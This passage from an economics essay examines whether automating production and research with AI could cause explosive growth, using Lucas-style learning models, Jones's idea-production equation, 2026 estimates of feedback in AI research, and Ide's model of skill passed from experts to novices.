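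| Land's share of income | Growth before automation | Growth after automation |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2.0% | 128% |
| 5% | 1.8% | 24% |
| 10% | 1.7% | 11% |
| 20% | 1.4% | 4.5% |

Davidson describes a similar 2001 model by Robin Hanson in which the productivity of computers doubles every two years and full automation raises growth from 4.3% to 45%.

These calculations bear on an objection in the Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to (Explosive) Growth* (2023), which calls explosive growth a "trivial consequence" of models in which output is exactly proportional to capital. Solow and Davidson made the same complaint about learning. Here it concerns the exponent on capital, and it is correct about the very long run.

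Over decades it is much weaker. With land's share at 5%, the inputs that investment can increase have a combined exponent of 0.95, and growth still settles at 24% a year if skill keeps rising at 2% a year. If skill stopped rising, growth would fade to zero, as the post argues. But an economy growing at 30% a year would take 67 years to slow to 15%, and by then its output would have risen about 500,000-fold.

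If capital were growing at only 5% just after automation, its growth rate would also rise slowly, taking about 110 years to reach even 12%. The long-run figure of 24% is therefore not a forecast for the decades after automation. Growth in those decades would depend mainly on the price of machine workers and how quickly they improved.

A more doubtful assumption is that land's share would stay at 5% while output rose thousands of times. Trammell and Korinek accept that if machines cannot easily make up for scarce resources, land's share would eventually approach 100% and growth would stop. They think this is far off, because people use less than one five-thousandth as much energy as reaches the Earth's surface in sunlight. But if energy use grew with output at 24% a year, it would rise 5,000-fold in about 40 years. Using energy more efficiently could delay the limit, but it is not remote if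 growth is that fast.

The Foundation for American Innovation also doubts that there would be enough demand, since people have only 24 hours a day in which to consume. Erdil and Besiroglu partly accept a related worry. When the human population doubles, output can double by supplying the same goods to twice as many people, but machine workers are not consumers, so the additional goods have to go to the people who already exist. They reply that incomes differ enormously even within rich countries, so giving everyone the living standard of the richest residents would raise output by orders of magnitude without new kinds of goods. This is a good answer for the early years of explosive growth, but it weakens after several decades.

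### No acceleration in the data to 2025

Nordhaus proposed tests of whether economies are approaching such a transition. If they were, capital should be replacing labour more easily, output growth should be rising, information technology should be making up a rapidly growing part of the capital stock, and capital's share of income should be increasing markedly. In 2021 he found only a modest rise in capital's share, which had other likely causes. Trammell and Korinek report that updating the tests to 2025 does not change these conclusions. The supply chains for robots and computer equipment also show little sign of an investment-driven explosion.

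Investment gives an idea of how far the US economy is from the altered Lucas model. With α at 1/3, owners in the model put two-thirds of their investment into machine workers, or about 13% of output if they save 20%. In 2024, US spending on all information processing equipment was under 2% of output, and most of that spending had nothing to do with replacing workers.

The tests show that machine workers had not become a large part of the economy by 2025. They provide little evidence about what would happen if such workers became cheap and capable enough to do most jobs. Trammell and Korinek also warn that if research were automated first, the economic data might show almost no sign of the change beforehand.

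## When machines do the learning: AI in the production of skill

Apart from existing skill, the only input to Lucas's learning rule is people's time. AI systems improve differently. Their developers spend computing power on experiments and training runs, and increasingly use existing AI systems to do the research. Computing power is capital, so people can buy more of it as output grows. To include this in the model, replace study time with computing capital, K:

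dh/dt = B h^φ K^η

The new exponent, η, measures how strongly extra computing power speeds up learning. At η = 0.5, quadrupling computing power doubles the yearly gain in skill.

Suppose that machines do all the learning but the goods sector still needs people. Then h has to be knowledge that machines discover and people can apply without years of study, such as a better design. In Lucas's goods sector, capital grows in the long run in proportion to skill times the number of workers. With a constant workforce, K is therefore proportional to h, and the rule becomes

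dh/dt = constant × h^(φ+η)

This is the earlier learning rule with φ+η in place of φ. Growth fades if φ+η is below 1, and skill becomes infinite at a finite date if φ+η is above 1. Capital lags behind when growth accelerates, which delays that date, but Aghion and colleagues prove for a more general model that growth still becomes infinite in finite time.

If φ is 1, as Lucas assumed, growth becomes explosive whenever computers contribute to learning at all (η > 0), unless extra computing eventually stops helping. Trammell and Korinek describe theories in which it does stop helping, because researchers cannot speed up work that has to happen in sequence. In these theories the growth rate has a ceiling, and automating research only brings the economy to it sooner.

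### How hard ideas are to find

Trammell and Korinek analyse automated research with Jones's equation. If capital can replace researchers while people still make the goods, growth is explosive when λ, the return to adding researchers, exceeds β, which measures how fast ideas get harder to find. They do not mention Lucas, but substituting φ = 1−β and η = λ turns their condition into φ+η > 1.

Economists can estimate the ratio λ/β by comparing how fast a technology improves with how fast its research workforce grows. Trammell and Korinek cite an estimate by Nicholas Bloom and colleagues of about 1/3 for the whole economy, far too low for an explosion. For computer chips the ratio is about 5, assuming the industry gained nothing from research elsewhere. Chip performance doubled about every 18 months, while the number of people working on chips grew a fifth as quickly. For AI software the ratio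 seems to be above 1.

The ratio determines whether φ+η is above or below 1, but not by how much. If the ratio is 1/3, λ could be 1 and β 3, and each doubling of skill would cut growth by three quarters. But λ could also be 0.3 and β 0.9, and each doubling would then cut growth by only about a third.

With the economy-wide ratio, automating research raises long-run growth only slightly. If the population grows at 1% a year, the growth rate of ideas rises from 0.33% to 0.5%. The transition could still be dramatic. The Nvidia chips of early 2026 could run 10 million human-level systems, about as many as the world now has researchers. If all of these systems did research and chip capacity kept growing at its recent pace, they would outnumber today's human researchers twelve to one after three years.

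Machines might also face better values of λ and β than people do. The average ability of researchers seems to have fallen as more people have gone into research, and Lorenz Ekerdt and Kai-Jie Wu estimate a ratio of about 3/5 without this effect. Developers can avoid the decline by copying their best system, though 3/5 is still below 1. Aghion and colleagues distinguish two reasons why ideas get harder to find. First, researchers have more and more to learn before they reach the frontier, which may not be a problem for an AI system that can absorb far more than a person. Second, people have already made the easiest discoveries, which greater intelligence cannot change.

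It is also doubtful that quantity can substitute for quality, as Lucas assumes when he counts one worker of skill 2 as two workers of skill 1. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) rejects this assumption for AI research, because it implies that enough first-year computer science students could outdo Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's first GPT models. The paper's model separates gains in capability, which let AI systems do a larger share of research tasks, from gains in efficiency, which let them get more done per unit of computing on the tasks they can already do. On this view, millions of machine researchers add little to tasks that none of them can perform.

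### Partly automated research

An explosion does not strictly require machines to do all the research. Aghion and colleagues assume that capital has an exponent α in making goods and η in making ideas, and interpret each as the share of tasks that machines do. If ideas enter goods production with an exponent x, growth is explosive when

x/(1−α) × η/(1−φ) > 1

The first factor is how much capital eventually rises, in percent, when ideas improve by 1%. The second is how much ideas eventually improve, in percent, when capital rises by 1%. If their product is above 1, each round of improvement leads to a larger one. Skill in Lucas's goods sector has the exponent 1−α, so the first factor is 1 and the condition is again φ+η > 1. In Aghion and colleagues' example, machines do half the tasks in both sectors and φ is also 1/2, so growth is explosive if x is above 1/2.

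This depends on an elasticity of substitution of exactly 1. Aghion and colleagues consider values below 1 more natural. At such values, the tasks left to people limit research just as they limit production, and if φ is below 1, automating a fixed share of research raises the level of ideas but not their long-run growth rate. Continued automation can raise that rate. At an elasticity of 0.5, automating 1% of the remaining research tasks each year has the same effect as 2% annual growth in the number of researchers. With λ at 1 and β at 3, that adds about 0.7 percentage points to the growth of ideas.

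The table combines these results with those for machine workers in production. It assumes that the population is constant, that there are no fixed factors, and that machines can do every task in any sector where they appear.

| | People do the learning | Machines do the learning |
|---|---|---|
| **People make the goods** | Constant growth if φ = 1; fading growth if φ is below 1 | Infinite output at a finite date if φ+η is above 1; constant growth at exactly 1; fading growth below 1 |
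| **Machines make the goods** | Growth rate rises exponentially if φ = 1, and more slowly if φ is below 1 | Infinite output at a finite date for any positive η |

The bottom right result still holds if land plays a modest role. In the earlier example with land's share at 5%, output and capital grow twelve times as fast as skill once machines make the goods. The condition for an explosion is then φ+12η > 1, which holds if λ/β is above 1/12. Even the economy-wide estimate of 1/3 is well above that. Whether research productivity is high enough therefore matters much more if people still have to make the goods. Trammell and Korinek likewise find that automating production raises growth under most assumptions, while automating research alone may or may not.

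### Learning at machine speed

With human skill initially growing at 0.9% a year and an exponent of 1.1, skill reached infinity in 1,111 years. That time is inversely proportional to the starting growth rate. If machine skill starts out growing at 50% a year, which is slower than the yearly halving of AI's computing needs, it reaches infinity in 20 years with an exponent of 1.1. With an exponent of 0.9, its growth rate halves in 20 years.

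Ten years would then be enough to tell the two exponents apart, while a century of human learning is not enough. In that time, skill would rise about 58-fold with an exponent of 0.9, 148-fold with an exponent of exactly 1, and 1,000-fold with an exponent of 1.1.

The slowdown in growth is also less reassuring at this speed. With an exponent of 0.9, machines are about 1,000 times as skilled as at the start by the time their growth rate has halved. With an exponent of 0.5, the growth rate halves after four years, when skill has only quadrupled. For the next few decades, growth with an exponent slightly below 1 would look more like an explosion than like growth with an exponent of 0.5.

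### How strong the feedback is in AI research

A single learning exponent leaves out how progress in one field of research helps another. Better software helps engineers design chips, for example, and better chips let software researchers run more experiments. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models a network of research sectors linked in this way. It also includes an economic loop, in which higher output pays for more research. Growth is explosive if the two kinds of feedback together outweigh the diminishing returns to ideas.

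Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, express this condition with a matrix. Each entry gives the percentage by which progress in one input speeds up when another input improves by 1%, and growth is explosive if the matrix's largest eigenvalue is above 1. Suppose, as a made-up example, that 1% better software speeds up software progress by 0.7% and chip progress by 0.4%, while 1% better chips speed up chip progress by 0.7% and software progress by 0.4%. Growth in either sector alone would fade, because 0.7 is below 1. But if both improve by 1%, progress in each speeds up by 1.1%, so growth is explosive. Here 1.1 is the largest eigenvalue, which plays the same role as the learning exponent in the one-sector model.

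In a simple simulation calibrated to trends in AI progress, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues find that fully automating software research, with only 5% automation in other sectors, leads to a singularity within six years. A modest exponent is enough to produce this result in the one-sector formula. If skill starts out tripling every year, which is one estimate of the pace of software efficiency, it becomes infinite in six years with an exponent of 1.15, whereas its growth rate halves over the same period with an exponent of 0.85. The result depends heavily on small differences in the strength of the feedback, and on the assumption that software research is fully automated.

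Cunningham and colleagues try to measure whether AI research has reached that point, holding computing power and staff constant. They measure AI systems' capabilities with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which puts results from many benchmarks on a common scale. They assume that 1% more research effort eventually makes software 1% more efficient, because research inputs and software efficiency have both roughly tripled each year. Judging from past models, a 1% gain in efficiency adds about 0.065 points to the index. A one-point improvement must therefore raise research effort by at least 15% to produce another full point.

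Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimate the actual figure at 9%. In a 2026 survey, Anthropic staff said AI made them about four times as productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when the evidence did not clearly show that AI made engineers faster. A fourfold gain over those 16 points is 9% per point, compounded. The researchers think the staff overestimated their gain, and conclude that progress was not yet sustaining its own acceleration.

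Other estimates would shift the comparison in either direction. A separate survey of technical workers found gains of 1.4 to 2 times, which would be only 2% to 4% per point. However, a newer estimate has software efficiency growing tenfold a year. If research inputs still only tripled, the threshold would fall to about 7%, below the 9% figure. That 9% is also an average over 16 points, so it hides any recent change. If the whole fourfold gain came in the last eight points, the recent figure would be 17%.

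Cunningham and colleagues also collect other evidence suggesting that the feedback is strengthening. In April 2026, an Anthropic model chose a better next step in AI research than human researchers did 64% of the time, up from 50% for the company's 2025 models. OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research computing devoted to running coding models had grown 100-fold in six months. Neither figure can be converted into the percentage used in the condition, but both make an average starting in early 2025 a poor guide to late 2026.

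Limited computing power and partial automation could weaken the feedback even if it crossed the threshold. About 90% of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went to experiments and other work outside the final training runs. If machine researchers need experiments as much as human ones do, additional machine researchers will mostly wait for chips. AI may also speed up only part of the work. If training has two equally expensive steps and AI improves just one, the total cost can fall by at most half. Cunningham and colleagues expect such limits to produce growth spurts, in which progress accelerates for a while and then stalls. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues find that bottlenecks do not prevent an explosion if machines take over the remaining tasks fast enough.

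The skill that improves AI may also differ from the skill that makes goods. Lucas uses the same h for both, so a person who gets better at learning also gets better at working. Cunningham and colleagues separate narrow capabilities, which help with AI research, from broad ones, which raise economic output. AI could become extremely good at making software more efficient, where results are easy to check, while improving slowly at messier work. Aghion and colleagues make a similar point about physical tasks. Computers have become about 100 billion times faster since the Second World War, but economic growth has not accelerated.

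Rapid progress can also discourage companies from paying for innovation, because each innovation has less time to earn back its cost before another replaces it. Aghion and colleagues describe a case in which machines do the first stage of each innovation and people do the second. As machines speed up the first stage, the reward for the human work shrinks, and growth can slow.

### When learning still depends on people

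Much of AI systems' knowledge comes from text that people wrote. Trammell and Korinek suggest that further large advances may require data on what people learn on the job. The supply of such data would grow with economic activity, not computing power, so even a data centre full of brilliant AI researchers could run short of it. Trammell and Korinek also estimate that machines need about 10,000 times as many examples as people to learn the same thing, and report that AI's data requirements have roughly halved each year. At that rate the gap would close in about 13 years.

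AI may interfere with how people learn from one another. Lucas simply assumed that the young start with skill in proportion to their elders'. *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge* (Ide, 2026) models one way that skill might be passed on. People spend the first period of their lives as novices and the second as experts. Novices do routine tasks for an expert, pick up skills that no manual contains, and end up as skilled as the expert.

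Growth comes from the best experts each teaching more than one novice. In a numerical illustration, every expert needs 1.7 novices, so the top 59% of experts can employ all the novices. The rest teach nobody, and their skills are lost. As a result, output grows by 30% per period. Machines then take over some of the routine work, and each expert needs only 1.2 novices. Output immediately rises by 68%, partly because machines do the tasks better and partly because the novices whom the best experts no longer need go to work for weaker experts, who can now also produce.

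But those novices now learn from worse mentors. Growth falls permanently to under 10% per period, and by the third period output is slightly lower than it would have been without the automation. Judging by Ide's discount factor, a period is about ten years, so annual growth drops from about 2.7% to 0.9%. He chose these numbers to draw a graph, not to estimate what AI will do. The mechanism is interesting because it slows growth even though every novice still has a job.

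Experts in this model can automate more than is good for society. Novices would pay to work for the best mentors, but they have no savings, they cannot borrow against future skill, and wages cannot fall below zero. Experts therefore ignore part of what the training is worth to later generations. Lucas's external effect leads people to study too little for a similar reason.

Machines can also raise growth if they save experts enough supervision time for the best of them to run more projects and take on more novices in total. Ide thinks the early evidence on generative AI looks more like displacement. One study he cites finds that firms adopting it cut junior employment by 9% relative to other firms, with no change for senior staff, and another finds a 16% relative decline for young workers in the most exposed occupations. Other studies find little effect or even gains for young workers. None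 of these studies tracks junior workers to their next employer, so they cannot show whether those workers end up with worse mentors.

Ide also mentions that AI might absorb experts' unwritten skills and teach them to anyone, which would make good mentors less scarce. If machines did both the learning and the producing, a decline in human skill would no longer slow output. The danger he describes is greatest if, for decades, AI can do junior work but cannot replace the experts.
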